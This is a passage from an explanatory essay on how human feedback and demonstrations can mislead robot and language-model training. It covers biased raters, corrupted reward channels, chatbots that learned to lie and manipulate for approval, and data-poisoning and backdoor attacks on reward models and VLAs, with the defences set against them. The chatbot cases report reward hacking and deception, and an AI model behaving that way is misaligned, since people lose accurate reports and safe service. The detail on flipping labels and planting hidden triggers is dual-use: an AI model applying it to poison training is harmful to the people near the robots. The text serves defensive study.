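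Developers can test for that difference by putting some pairs back into the queue, with the clips in the opposite order, and counting how often a trainer contradicts an earlier answer. A trainer who randomly reverses 10% of their answers will contradict themselves on about 18% of the repeated pairs. A short-sighted trainer may be consistent, so developers would also need to cut some clips short and check whether removing the ending changes the trainer's preference. Repeats cost money, but they only need to be a small part of the work. Programs can also filter out some suspicious answers.

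### Disagreement and shared bias

Trainers can follow the same instructions and still teach different things. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their responses and found two large groups. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Eleven of those 16 had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of them had understood the goal. Perhaps they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

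The first group scolded the dog for stepping back along the path and the second group praised it, so averaging their feedback would partly cancel it out. A model trained on the average would treat walking away from the house as roughly harmless, which neither group intended. The second group's feedback also creates the simplest praise loop, since a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth between two tiles.

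An averaged reward model trained on comparisons can even get the overall preference backwards. Suppose 70% of the people who use a robot like quick handovers slightly more than slow ones, with a reward difference of 1. The other 30% have a tremor and find quick handovers frightening, with a difference of −4. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4), or −0.5, so slow handovers are better on average. If each person answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group chooses the quick handover 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8%, so the quick one wins 51.7% of all comparisons. The reward model learns a difference of $\ln(0.517/0.483)$, or about +0.07, in favour of quick handovers.

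That difference is tiny, but if nothing else separates the two options, a policy that maximises the reward will choose the quick handover every time, rather than 51.7% of the time. The robot therefore learned to frighten the people with a tremor, even though they had given clear, consistent answers.

A developer can find this kind of disagreement by recording who gave each answer and fitting a separate reward model to each trainer or group. If the models rank the same handovers differently, pooling the answers will hide a real conflict. Comparing the overall agreement rate with an expected level is less useful, because a rate of 51.7% can be mistaken for indifference or carelessness.

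A bias that all the trainers share is harder to find, because their answers agree. Imagine that trainers sit at a desk and watch clips of a robot carrying a knife past someone. Waiting is boring, and the person in the clip never gets hurt, so the trainers care more about speed than about distance. From their answers, the reward model might learn

$$R = -0.5\,t + 0.01\,d$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds and $d$ is the closest distance to the person in centimetres. Passing at 80 cm in six seconds scores −2.2, and passing at 40 cm in five seconds scores −2.1. The trainers may be quite happy with that choice. But passing at 5 cm in four seconds scores −1.95, which is better still, and the robot will move towards it during practice even if no trainer ever saw a clip closer than 40 cm. Each answer was reasonable for the clips it compared, and the reward model extended the same exchange rate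 to distances where it no longer made sense.

More trainers with the same habits wouldn't help, so the developer has to measure the hazard separately, for example by plotting how close the robot comes to a person after each round of training. If that distance keeps shrinking while ratings improve, the trainers' preferences are making the robot more dangerous. Having trainers compare pairs of examples from the new, closer range may fix the reward, as long as the developer does this before the robot practises near real people.

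### The corrupt reward channel

A reward-maximising robot also tends to seek out places where the feedback is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues put sensor faults, software bugs and mistaken evaluations into one mathematical model. Every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, but the robot receives the observed reward

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

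where the function $C_s$ describes how the feedback goes wrong in that state. If the feedback is accurate, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot then prefers the shower to cleaning the house. They also cite a real case from a boat-racing game, in which a program circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race.

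Ordinary noise averages out, but these errors recur whenever the robot returns to the same state, so every visit seems to confirm that the reward is high. In standard reinforcement learning, the robot learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so evidence from other states can't contradict a false reading. A more capable learning program makes the problem worse because it finds the faulty state sooner.

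Everitt and colleagues prove that no learning method can solve the problem without further assumptions. They measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy that knew the truth. If every possible true reward and every possible corruption are allowed, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi')$$

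where both sides refer to the worst case. No policy can do better than half the worst possible regret. Suppose the robot gets a high reading in the shower and a moderate one for baking cakes. In one possible world, the shower really is wonderful. In another, the shower reading is false and the cakes are what people want. The robot receives identical data in both, so whatever it chooses will be wrong in one of them.

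Designing the robot to treat readings as evidence about the true reward, instead of as the thing to maximise, doesn't solve this either. The researchers show that such a robot can still have nearly the worst possible regret, even if only a limited number of states have faulty feedback, because it can't tell which states those are.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to let the robot learn about a state while it is somewhere else. Suppose a robot carries knives through a bright kitchen and a dark hallway, where the camera image is so dark that a remote rater approves everything. If feedback always concerns the place where the robot is, the hallway will look like the best place for a careless handover. If the robot can also ask someone in the kitchen how to hand over a knife in the hallway, the answers will conflict, which shows that some of the feedback is wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove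 that the robot can learn the true rewards if it can get feedback about each state from at least one place known to be reliable. Otherwise, if up to $q$ places give faulty feedback, it needs feedback about each state from more than $2q$ places (five if $q = 2$), so that the accurate reports always outnumber the faulty ones.

Comparing stored recordings solves part of the problem, because the rater judges the handover later and away from the robot. But a recording from the hallway is still dark. The robot needs information from a source other than that camera, such as a person's description or a careful evaluation in a laboratory.

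The proof also assumes that errors in feedback depend on where the feedback arrives, not on what it concerns. Everitt and colleagues say that systematic human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. If all trainers undervalue keeping a safe distance, they will make the same mistake in the kitchen, the hallway and the laboratory, and a majority vote will not correct it.

When no second source of feedback is available, some randomness in the agent's choices can help. One test used a grid where several goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, chose the tile that seemed best. A quantilising agent chose at random among all the tiles whose observed reward passed a threshold. The table gives the average reward per step over 100 runs.

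| Method | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with more random choices (softmax) | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely because it settled on a single tile in each run, and sometimes that was the faulty tile. It also needs good options to outnumber faulty ones. This approach may suit a robot choosing between cleaning routes, but even a small chance of picking the wrong way to hand over a knife is a problem.

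Q-learning and the quantilising agent both earned an observed reward of about 0.92, so a developer looking only at that reward could not have told them apart. But Q-learning spent almost all its time on the faulty tile, while the quantilising agent often stayed on a goal tile. If a robot suddenly starts to earn high rewards in one room, pose or kind of lighting, someone should carefully check the highest-scoring attempts. They should also check a random sample to see whether the reward is accurate elsewhere.

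### Training on users' approval

Companies could also collect feedback from the people who use their robots, which would cost much less than paying raters. In 2024, researchers tested how this might affect chatbots. They trained several small language models on simulated conversations in which another model played the user and rated the replies. They used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

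The chatbots learned to do harm to win approval. One acting as a therapist encouraged drug use. Another, whose booking tool always failed, told users their bookings had gone through. When the researchers made only 2% of the users easy to exploit, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language mostly failed to detect the change.

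Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data only partly helped. The booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started trying to talk users out of travelling. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the extreme replies, yet the model still learned to produce them. It seems to have learned from slightly harmful replies earning better ratings than harmless ones, and extended that pattern to more harmful replies. The robot in the earlier example that passed ever closer to people would be extending a similar pattern with distance.

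The users in these experiments were programs, so the results show what training can do when some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users would reward it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave real people limited time to check a model's answers. After RLHF, the model's answers were no more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones more often.

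A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited flattery. Results from its usual tests and small user trials had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

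None of these systems was a robot, and several differences matter. Most VLAs learn mainly by copying demonstrations, so user approval would affect only those that a company later tunes on ratings. Physical failures, such as a broken cup, are also easier to check than bad advice. Robots also practise slowly. The chatbot experiments used about 130,000 starting situations. The same number of one-minute handovers would take one robot 90 days, though a fleet of 1,000 could finish them in just over two hours.

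The incentive to win approval carries over well to robots. An owner rates what they notice, so a robot could earn approval by pushing broken pieces under a cupboard. Someone who likes being served quickly might approve each time the robot hands them a knife blade first, until it cuts them. A home robot can also recognise faces and voices, so it might learn to be careless only with people who never complain. An average rating across all households would hide this, so a developer should compare approval with measured hazards for each household, especially those that always give top marks.

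## How malicious trainers change what a robot learns

Careless trainers make mistakes throughout the data, but a malicious trainer can give false answers only where they matter most. Someone who wants a robot to hand over knives blade first can lie about knives and answer honestly about cups, doors and laundry. The honest answers help hide the false ones, because a company that checks a sample will probably conclude that the trainer is reliable.

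### Who could poison the training data

The table lists six possible attackers, with what each can change and what limits them.

| Attacker | What they can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Labels on the clips they receive | They can't alter the clips or other people's labels |
| Remote operator | Movements in demonstrations and takeovers | Someone else may delete or mark down the recording |
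| User | Requests to the robot and votes on the results | They can't choose the robot's movements directly |
| Data supplier | Recordings, instructions and labels in everything they sell | The developer may also buy from others |
| Training platform | Everything the developer uploads, and the training program itself | The developer may test the finished robot |
| Author of the rating guidelines | The standard that honest raters apply | Raters may notice that a rule is dangerous |

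In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention that attackers could supply false ratings through crowdsourcing sites, outsourcing companies, bribery or malicious software on a user's device. They argue that even a person who checks the ratings can't reliably spot the false ones, since an odd preference may be sincere. These attackers are limited mainly by the cost of creating accounts or paying people. But some projects have few raters. One public language-model dataset has about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled by only 70 people, so four malicious raters could corrupt nearly 6% of it.

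An operator can teach a robot harmful behaviour without falsifying a label, because behaviour cloning copies whatever movements the operator makes. The steps where an operator takes control can also have a disproportionate influence, because some programs train on them much more often than on the robot's own steps.

Data suppliers can affect many robots at once. Li and colleagues warn that developers typically fine-tune VLAs on demonstrations from varied, possibly unvetted sources. Open X-Embodiment, a collection used for several VLAs, combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. That is an average of nearly 50,000 each, so one compromised contributor could have a large effect.

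A training platform can see and change the whole dataset. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) point out that many developers use ready-made RLHF software because they lack the expertise to write their own. People have downloaded one such library, TRL, more than 8 million times. Entezami and Naseh built a malicious platform to show what one could do, though they don't accuse any existing tool of tampering.

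Whoever writes the rating guidelines can teach a robot harmful behaviour even if every rater labels honestly. If they tell raters to judge knife handovers only by speed, careful raters will prefer the faster, blade-first handover. Because these raters agree with one another, a company that checks for unreliable raters won't detect the problem.

### What an attacker might want

Some attackers may only want the robot to work badly, perhaps to damage a competitor. This takes little skill, since in B-Pref's simulations a teacher who flipped 10% of their answers at random often ruined the result. But poor performance is easy to notice, because the robot falls over or drops things in ordinary tests.

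Other attackers want the robot to learn a particular behaviour, known as the target policy. For example, the robot might work normally except that it offers knives blade first. Tests will reveal this only if they include knife handovers and someone checks which way the blade points.

A backdoor is harder to find because the harmful behaviour appears only when a trigger is present. A robot with a backdoor might hand knives over safely unless there is a red mug on the counter. A rater can only use a trigger that already appears in the clips, whereas an operator or supplier can also add one to the scene.

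### How nine labels can reverse a preference

Suppose a company has 10,000 comparisons of household tasks. Only 20 involve knives, and in 18 of those, trainers preferred the robot to hand over the knife handle first. If an attacker flips nine of those 18 labels, nine comparisons favour handle first and 11 favour blade first. The attacker has reversed the learned preference by changing 0.09% of the data, unless something else in the dataset corrects it.

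Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the handle-first handover's reward was higher by $\ln(18/2)$, or about 2.2, before the attack. After the attack, the blade-first handover's reward is higher by $\ln(11/9)$, or about 0.2. Even that small lead makes a reward-maximising robot offer the blade every time.

Nine random mistakes would almost certainly not have this effect, because there is about a 98% chance that they would miss all 20 knife comparisons. The developer is unlikely to notice the attack by checking how well the reward model predicts people's choices. On a fresh set of honest comparisons with the same mix of tasks, the model would be right on 10% of the knife pairs instead of 90%, but its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.16 percentage points.

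An attacker who could only add comparisons would need 17, which would still be a tiny addition to the dataset. More are needed because flipping a label removes a vote for the handle and adds one for the blade, while adding a label only adds a vote for the blade.

Other data may protect the robot. Suppose the dataset also has 180 comparisons involving scissors and other sharp tools, and the handle won 162 of them. If the reward model treats all sharp objects alike, it learns from 200 comparisons, and the nine false labels leave the handle ahead by 171 to 29. To reverse the preference, the attacker would have to flip 81 labels, which is nine times as many but still only 0.81% of the data. A developer can't tell from the dataset alone whether the reward model will generalise from scissors to knives, so they would have to test it.

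The calculation also assumes that the attacker can change the right labels. If the company assigns each pair to a random rater, malicious raters would need to make up about 45% of the workforce to reverse the knife preference. A platform or supplier with access to all 10,000 comparisons would need to change only nine labels. A single rater could do the same if the company assigned all the knife clips to that person, which is plausible in robotics because projects are often small. For example, one expert supplied all the ratings in the vegetable-peeling study.

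### Poisoned comparisons in simulated control tasks

Wu and colleagues measured how far flipped labels could distort a reward model. They used three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a jointed arm (Reacher), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and a two-legged one (Walker2D). They also used the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Qbert, where the program sees only images.

The researchers recorded clips of random behaviour, each 30 steps long in the MuJoCo tests. For each pair, they marked the clip with the higher programmed reward as the winner, so no people gave any feedback. They then trained one reward model on the correct labels and picked out the clip it scored lowest. The attacker's task was to make a new reward model score that clip highly by flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels. More precisely, the attacker tried to maximise

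$$\Pr_{x}\big[\hat{R}(c) \ge \hat{R}(x)\big]$$

which is the probability that the target clip $c$ scores at least as high as a randomly chosen clip $x$ under the poisoned reward model $\hat{R}$. On this measure, a success rate of 50% means that the worst clip has risen to about the middle of the ranking, not that the attack worked in half the attempts. The table shows the results of the best attacks.

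| Environment | Labels flipped | Success in promoting the worst clip |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5% | Over 60% |
| Hopper | 10% | About 90% |
| Reacher | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Walker2D | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

Flipping the same number of labels did much more damage in some environments than in others. Lowering the best clip's score was generally easier than raising the worst clip's score. In Hopper, flipping 1% of the labels was enough to lower the best clip's score with nearly 100% success. This is worrying because an attacker can achieve much the same result by lowering the score of a safe handover as by raising the score of a dangerous one.

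In MuJoCo, attackers who didn't know the design of the reward model's network did about as well as those who did. When attackers flipped no more than 5% of labels, a quick, simple way of choosing which ones to flip worked about as well as a mathematically sophisticated one. Attackers who could see and change only part of the dataset were less successful, but their success fell gradually as their access shrank. The reward model's accuracy on other comparisons fell only slightly, especially with 1% to 5% of labels flipped. Wu and colleagues add that even a drop of more than ten percentage points might not arouse suspicion, because developers expect people to disagree.

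The paper's most striking result, 100% success with 0.3% of the labels flipped, comes from a test on a language model, not from the control tasks. The researchers attribute it to the dataset, which had many identical or similar answers to a limited set of questions. Flipping the labels on some of those answers strongly affected the target answer's score. Robot clips usually vary more, which may help explain the lower success rates in the control tasks. However, a company that records the same arm pouring the same cup of coffee all day may collect data as repetitive as the text.

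A corrupted reward model doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous robot. Wu and colleagues trained the language model on the poisoned reward. With 1% of the labels flipped, it chose the attacker's answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without an attack. With 5% flipped, the figure was 99%. They ran this experiment only once because it required so much computation. For the simulated robots, they measured only the scores and didn't train a policy on the poisoned reward. The clips also showed random movements, so a high score for the worst one doesn't mean a robot would learn anything as organised as a blade-first handover.

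Most earlier research had dealt with language models, so Zhou, Gao and Qi (2025) studied robots in *Data Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Robot Control Tasks*. They designed two attacks on datasets of human feedback and tested them in three offline reinforcement learning environments, where the program learns from stored recordings instead of new practice. They concluded that RLHF for robot control is vulnerable to poisoning, which makes it less likely that Wu and colleagues' results are peculiar to the environments they chose. But neither study shows what poisoned comparisons would do to a physical robot, because Wu and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and Zhou and colleagues' evidence comes from offline environments.

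### How existing defences performed

Wu and colleagues also tested four defences that other researchers had designed for ordinary classification. Two, spectral outlier detection and Meta-Sift, try to identify poisoned examples by how unusual they look and remove them before training. A third trains a reward model, deletes the comparisons it predicts worst, and trains again. The fourth, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and uses statistics to estimate what they should have been, which limits how much any single label can affect the result.

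None of the defences worked consistently. In MuJoCo, spectral detection and deleting badly predicted comparisons usually made little difference, while ALIBI helped considerably with Hopper and Walker2D but not with Reacher. In the Atari games, ALIBI was again the most effective, though deleting badly predicted comparisons was usually about as good. When the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, the attacks remained fairly successful against every defence in both sets of control tasks. For the language model, none of the defences tested had a significant effect, even with only 0.3% of the labels flipped.

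ALIBI's clearest success was on Amazon product reviews. With 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the attacker's success rate at promoting the worst review from 100% to about 60%, and the success rate at demoting the best review to about 40%. In the same setting, a linear reward model was harder to poison than a neural network. The attacker had to flip 10% of the labels to reach 100% success against the linear model, compared with 5% for the network. A linear model may not help much with robots, because it can't easily represent what people want from a complicated movement.

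Deleting badly predicted comparisons can remove honest labels, as the knife example shows. After the attack, the reward model gives the handle-first handover a 45% chance of winning. An honest label in its favour then adds 0.80 to the training loss, while a false one in favour of the blade adds 0.60, so a program that deletes the knife comparisons with the highest loss will start with the honest ones. This happens because the attacker's labels outnumber the honest ones in the few comparisons about knives, even though more than 99.9% of labels in the whole dataset are honest.

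Wu and colleagues also gave this defence an unrealistic advantage by setting the number of deletions to 1.5 times the number of flipped labels. A real developer generally doesn't know how many labels an attacker has flipped, or whether an attack happened at all.

### How many false comparisons an attack needs

A developer would like to know how many false labels a dataset can absorb before a robot learns the wrong thing. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied this mathematically for an attacker who adds comparisons to an honest dataset. They gave the attacker a lot of power. The attacker knows the environment, the honest data and the learning method, and can produce any pair of recordings they need. The attacker's problem is

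$$\min_{D}\ |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \big\lVert \pi^{\dagger} - \pi_{\bar{D}\cup D} \big\rVert_1 \le \epsilon$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the honest dataset, $D$ is the set of added comparisons, and $\pi_{\bar{D}\cup D}$ is the policy the program learns from both. The attacker wants to bring this policy within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ while adding as few comparisons as possible.

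Nika and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and blade direction. For one common version of RLHF, in which training also keeps the policy close to its starting point, they prove that the attacker never needs more than

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\xi}\left( \lambda \lVert \omega^{\dagger} \rVert^2 + \lVert \omega^{\dagger} \rVert\, \frac{2\bar{n}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \right) \right\rceil$$

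false comparisons. The weights $\omega^{\dagger}$ make the target policy the best one, $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, $\bar{n}$ is the number of honest comparisons, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.278.

Suppose there are 10,000 honest comparisons, $\lambda$ and the size of the weights are both 1, and each task is a single choice, so $\gamma$ is 0. The formula gives about 71,800 false comparisons, or roughly seven for every honest one. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, as it might be for a robot performing a long movement, the second term becomes 10,000 times larger and the bound is too high to be much use in practice.

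These numbers are consistent with the 17 added comparisons in the knife example, because the formula has to cover targets that conflict with almost everything in the honest data, while the knife attacker disagrees with only 20 comparisons. If the honest data already lead to the target policy, the attacker doesn't need to add anything. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the number of false comparisons the best attack needs. That many would be enough, but fewer might also work, so a developer can't treat the formula as a safety margin.

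Nika and colleagues prove a lower limit on how many false preferences an attacker needs under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. The limit grows with the square of the distance between the parameters of the attacker's target policy and those of the policy before tuning. They conclude that DPO tends to resist attacks better than RLHF when the two policies are far apart. For example, if a robot already offers knives handle first almost every time, DPO is more likely than RLHF to keep it that way.

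This lower limit has a serious weakness because the formula subtracts the number of honest comparisons, $\bar{n}$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the distance is 10 and the tolerance is negligible, the limit is $360 - \bar{n}$. With 10,000 honest comparisons, it is negative and rules out nothing. The DPO theory also covers only single choices, not sequences of movements.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, considered an attacker who flips existing labels. They studied DPO with a log-linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of its features. In this setting, flipping a particular label pushes the training by a fixed amount, whatever the policy has learned so far. To reach the target policy, the attacker has to cancel out the pull of the honest data with these pushes, so the number of flips $k$ must satisfy

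$$k \ge \frac{\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

where $g^{\dagger}$ measures how strongly the honest data would pull the policy away from the target, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, and $\beta$ is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each comparison.

This formula fits the knife example. Suppose the robot starts indifferent between the handle and the blade, and the attacker wants it to stay that way. The only relevant feature is 1 for a handle-first handover and −1 for a blade-first one. Each knife comparison then pulls with a strength of $\beta$, so 18 labels against two leave a net pull of $16\beta$. Dividing by $2\beta$ gives a minimum of eight flips, which leaves ten labels on each side. A ninth flip makes the robot prefer the blade.

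A limit of this kind can help a developer, because this attack would be impossible if no attacker could reach eight of those labels. Yang and colleagues also show that an attacker can't achieve some targets, however many labels they flip, and that finding out whether an attack is possible is computationally hard in general. But a flipped label has a fixed push only in simple policies. In a neural network such as a VLA, its effect generally depends on what the network has already learned, so the formula doesn't apply there. The researchers tested their theory on artificial data and a set of text preferences, not on robots.

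### What one user's votes did to a language model

A user has less access than a rater, a supplier or a platform, but may still do a lot of damage. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) imagined a single malicious user who could only write prompts and vote the replies up or down, and couldn't see anyone else's feedback. They then trained an openly available language model on a mixture of that user's votes and ordinary feedback.

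In one test, the attacker tried to teach the model invented facts, such as the existence of an animal called a wag. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples. Before the attack, the model preferred the false answer on 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so on 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. When the attacker could write the replies as well as vote on them, the figure rose to 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer relying on that test would have seen nothing wrong.

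The researchers also tried to teach the model false financial news while varying the amount of honest feedback. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the rate of false answers from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the rate still rose from 32% to 73%, although the attacker's share of the data had fallen from a third to an eleventh. A company therefore can't assume that many honest users will outweigh one malicious one. The honest feedback here was about unrelated subjects, so it did little to correct the false news, just as honest comparisons of laundry folding don't correct a preference about knives.

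A third test taught the model to write code with a security flaw. After training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, it preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, up from 3% or less. A later version of *LLM Hypnosis*, presented at ICLR 2026, found that the effects appeared with two different training methods, one of them DPO. However, the tests mostly measured which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability, not how often it would produce the false answer on its own in conversation.

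The malicious platform that Entezami and Naseh built also left few obvious signs. A developer gave it honest comparisons intended to reduce hate speech. The platform found the comparisons about hate speech and flipped their labels before training the reward model. Flipping all of them lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Flipping a quarter lowered the accuracies by only about two points and one point, respectively. A developer who had never seen the clean version could easily mistake any of these figures for an ordinary result.

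A user would need more time to carry out these attacks on a robot than on a chatbot. In the financial news test, 250 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate of about 75%. A chatbot user could produce that many replies quickly, but a robot would need more than four hours to complete 250 one-minute handovers.

A remote operator can poison a robot's training faster than a user can. The operator controls the robot's every movement and can record 360 demonstrations in eight hours if each takes 80 seconds. Robots commonly learn a new job from a few hundred demonstrations, so one person's shift could provide most or all of the training for that job.

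A user can approve a harmful action only after the robot performs it, so a robot that refuses to hold out a knife blade-first gives the user nothing harmful to approve. If the robot obeys and the manufacturer trains on the user's approval, that one command can affect the behaviour of every robot that receives the update. Refusing dangerous commands may therefore protect the training data as well as people nearby.

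### Backdoors in demonstrations

Most research on poisoning VLAs concerns backdoors in demonstrations. Li and colleagues list seven such attacks from 2025 and 2026, and report that a small share of poisoned demonstrations can create hidden behaviour while the robot still performs its normal tasks well.

The way behaviour cloning works helps to explain this. If a share $p$ of the demonstrations contains the trigger, the training error is

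$$E = (1-p)\,E_{\text{normal}} + p\,E_{\text{trigger}}$$

The first part measures how badly the policy copies the normal demonstrations, and the second how badly it copies the poisoned ones. A large network that can recognise the trigger can make both parts small, because it can learn a separate response for each situation without getting worse at normal handovers. If 50 out of 10,000 demonstrations have a red mug in view and all 50 are blade first, $p$ is only 0.5%, but every example the robot has seen with a red mug teaches it to offer the blade.

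Honest demonstrations can weaken such a backdoor if they happen to include the same object. If another 50 recordings showed a red mug and a handle-first handover, the network would have to find some other difference between the two groups of recordings or learn to use each type of handover about half the time. Varied training scenes may therefore offer some protection, although a developer can't cover every possible trigger.

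The attacks differ in what sets off the behaviour and what the robot then does. BadVLA, one of the earliest, mainly makes the robot stray from its task when the trigger appears. DropVLA makes it carry out a specific harmful action. Its trigger can combine a visual pattern with certain words in the instruction, in which case a test with only one of them wouldn't set off the action. GoBA uses ordinary three-dimensional objects as triggers, so the attacker doesn't need access to the robot's software after training. Such an object could also turn up by accident, and the robot might then hurt someone long after the attacker has stopped trying to trigger it.

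A trigger doesn't have to be visible. In an attack called State Backdoor, the trigger is the position of the robot's own joints at the start of the task, so a second camera or a careful look round the kitchen would not reveal anything unusual.

SilentDrift exploits the way many VLAs plan several movements from one camera image and carry them out before taking another. The robot that packed phones planned about 1.7 seconds at a time. That would be enough time for a robot to turn a blade towards someone if it carried out the whole plan without checking the camera. SilentDrift's deviations are smooth, so a monitor that detects sudden jerks may miss them. Clean-Action works more slowly, through demonstrations with tiny errors or pauses that look harmless individually but add up during a long task until the robot fails. An inspector who checks the recordings one moment at a time could reasonably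 approve all of them.

Developers are also vulnerable when they adapt a VLA with LoRA, a popular technique that needs little compute because it trains only a small number of additional parameters. Li and colleagues describe how a customer could send a poisoned dataset to a company that fine-tunes models. The resulting model has a backdoor that may harm whoever uses the robot next, even though the customer never had access to most of the model's parameters.

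This evidence is closer to how developers train robots than the work on flipped comparisons, because it involves VLAs and demonstrations. But much of it comes from a narrow range of systems. Most published studies of attacks and defences use OpenVLA, since anyone can download it, and Li and colleagues' comparison of success rates covers OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They associate State Backdoor with real-world environments, so some of the research goes beyond simulation. Still, simulated success rates are a poor guide to how reliably a backdoor would work in a real kitchen, where changes in lighting, a partly hidden object or a slightly different camera angle could stop the robot from recognising a visual trigger or make it mistake a harmless object for one.

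## Detecting bad feedback and limiting its effect on training

Developers could reverse false labels if they knew which ones were false, but they rarely do, so every safeguard relies on an assumption about how bad feedback differs from good. Developers might assume that bad raters will fail tests, disagree with other raters, give answers that the reward model rates as unlikely, or be few in number. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

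### Checking the trainers

The simplest check is to mix in some questions whose answers the developer already knows. For example, a rater might be asked to compare a clip of the robot setting down a cup with a clip of it throwing the cup. A rater who clicks at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right if there are ten of these questions.

Someone who lies only about knives will pass nearly all the test questions. In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 comparisons involved knives, so 500 test questions with the same mix of tasks would include only about one on knives. If the developer instead included ten knife questions, a rater who lies on half of all knife pairs would get all ten right only about 0.1% of the time. But the developer has to guess which hazard the attacker is targeting, and the test pairs have to look like ordinary ones. If every test shows an obvious stabbing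 motion, the attacker can answer those honestly and lie about subtler cases.

Asking several people about each pair doesn't require known answers. Suppose five raters judge every pair, each rater is malicious with probability 0.1, and honest raters are always right. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are malicious, which has a probability of

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 = 0.00856$$

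or about 0.9%. With one rater per pair it would be 10%, so the company gets a large improvement for five times the labelling cost. If honest raters also make mistakes 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on 5.1% of pairs.

This calculation assumes that malicious raters turn up independently. An attacker who controls 10% of the votes would do better to coordinate them. Three of the five votes decide a pair, so one or two false votes usually don't change the result, and a fourth adds nothing. By placing exactly three accomplices on each targeted pair, the attacker can decide one pair in six, or 16.7%, and choose which ones. Reversing the knife preference took nine false labels with one rater per pair. With five raters, it takes 27 false votes out of 50,000, or 0.05%.

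Assigning raters at random makes it much harder for malicious raters to outvote the others. If five of a company's 50 raters are malicious and a program picks five people at random for each pair, they will be the majority on about 0.5% of pairs. If raters can choose their own work, three of them can claim every pair involving a knife and form a majority each time. Random assignment doesn't protect against a platform that changes the votes afterwards, or against instructions to all five raters to ignore the blade.

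Instead of counting every vote equally, a program can give more weight to reliable raters. If rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and the raters err independently, the best weight is

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who answers at random gets zero. If the developer has no known answers, the program can estimate each rater's reliability from how often they agree with the others. It treats the majority answers as provisionally correct, scores each rater against them, recalculates the answers with the new weights, and repeats until the results stop changing much.

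Weighting works well against careless raters but can help a patient attacker, because the formula assumes that a person is equally reliable on every topic. Someone who answers carefully about cups, doors and laundry might get an estimated reliability of 99% and a weight of 4.6. Two honest raters with a reliability of 90% have a combined weight of 4.4, so the attacker outvotes them both on questions about knives. The developer could estimate reliability separately for sharp objects, but most raters will have judged too few of them. If accomplices cast most of the votes on knives, their agreement with one another will also cause the program to estimate that the honest raters are unreliable.

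Developers can't apply voting directly to demonstrations, because two operators never make exactly the same movement. They can instead ask other people to review each recording for specific hazards, such as where the blade points. Those reviews are ratings, so developers can check them the same way they check other ratings. Because robots learn so much from demonstrations, reviewing them is probably a better use of money than getting a fifth opinion on every comparison.

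### Filtering labels by surprise

A program can also look for bad labels without knowing who gave them. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that the reward model predicts badly early in training is more likely to be wrong.

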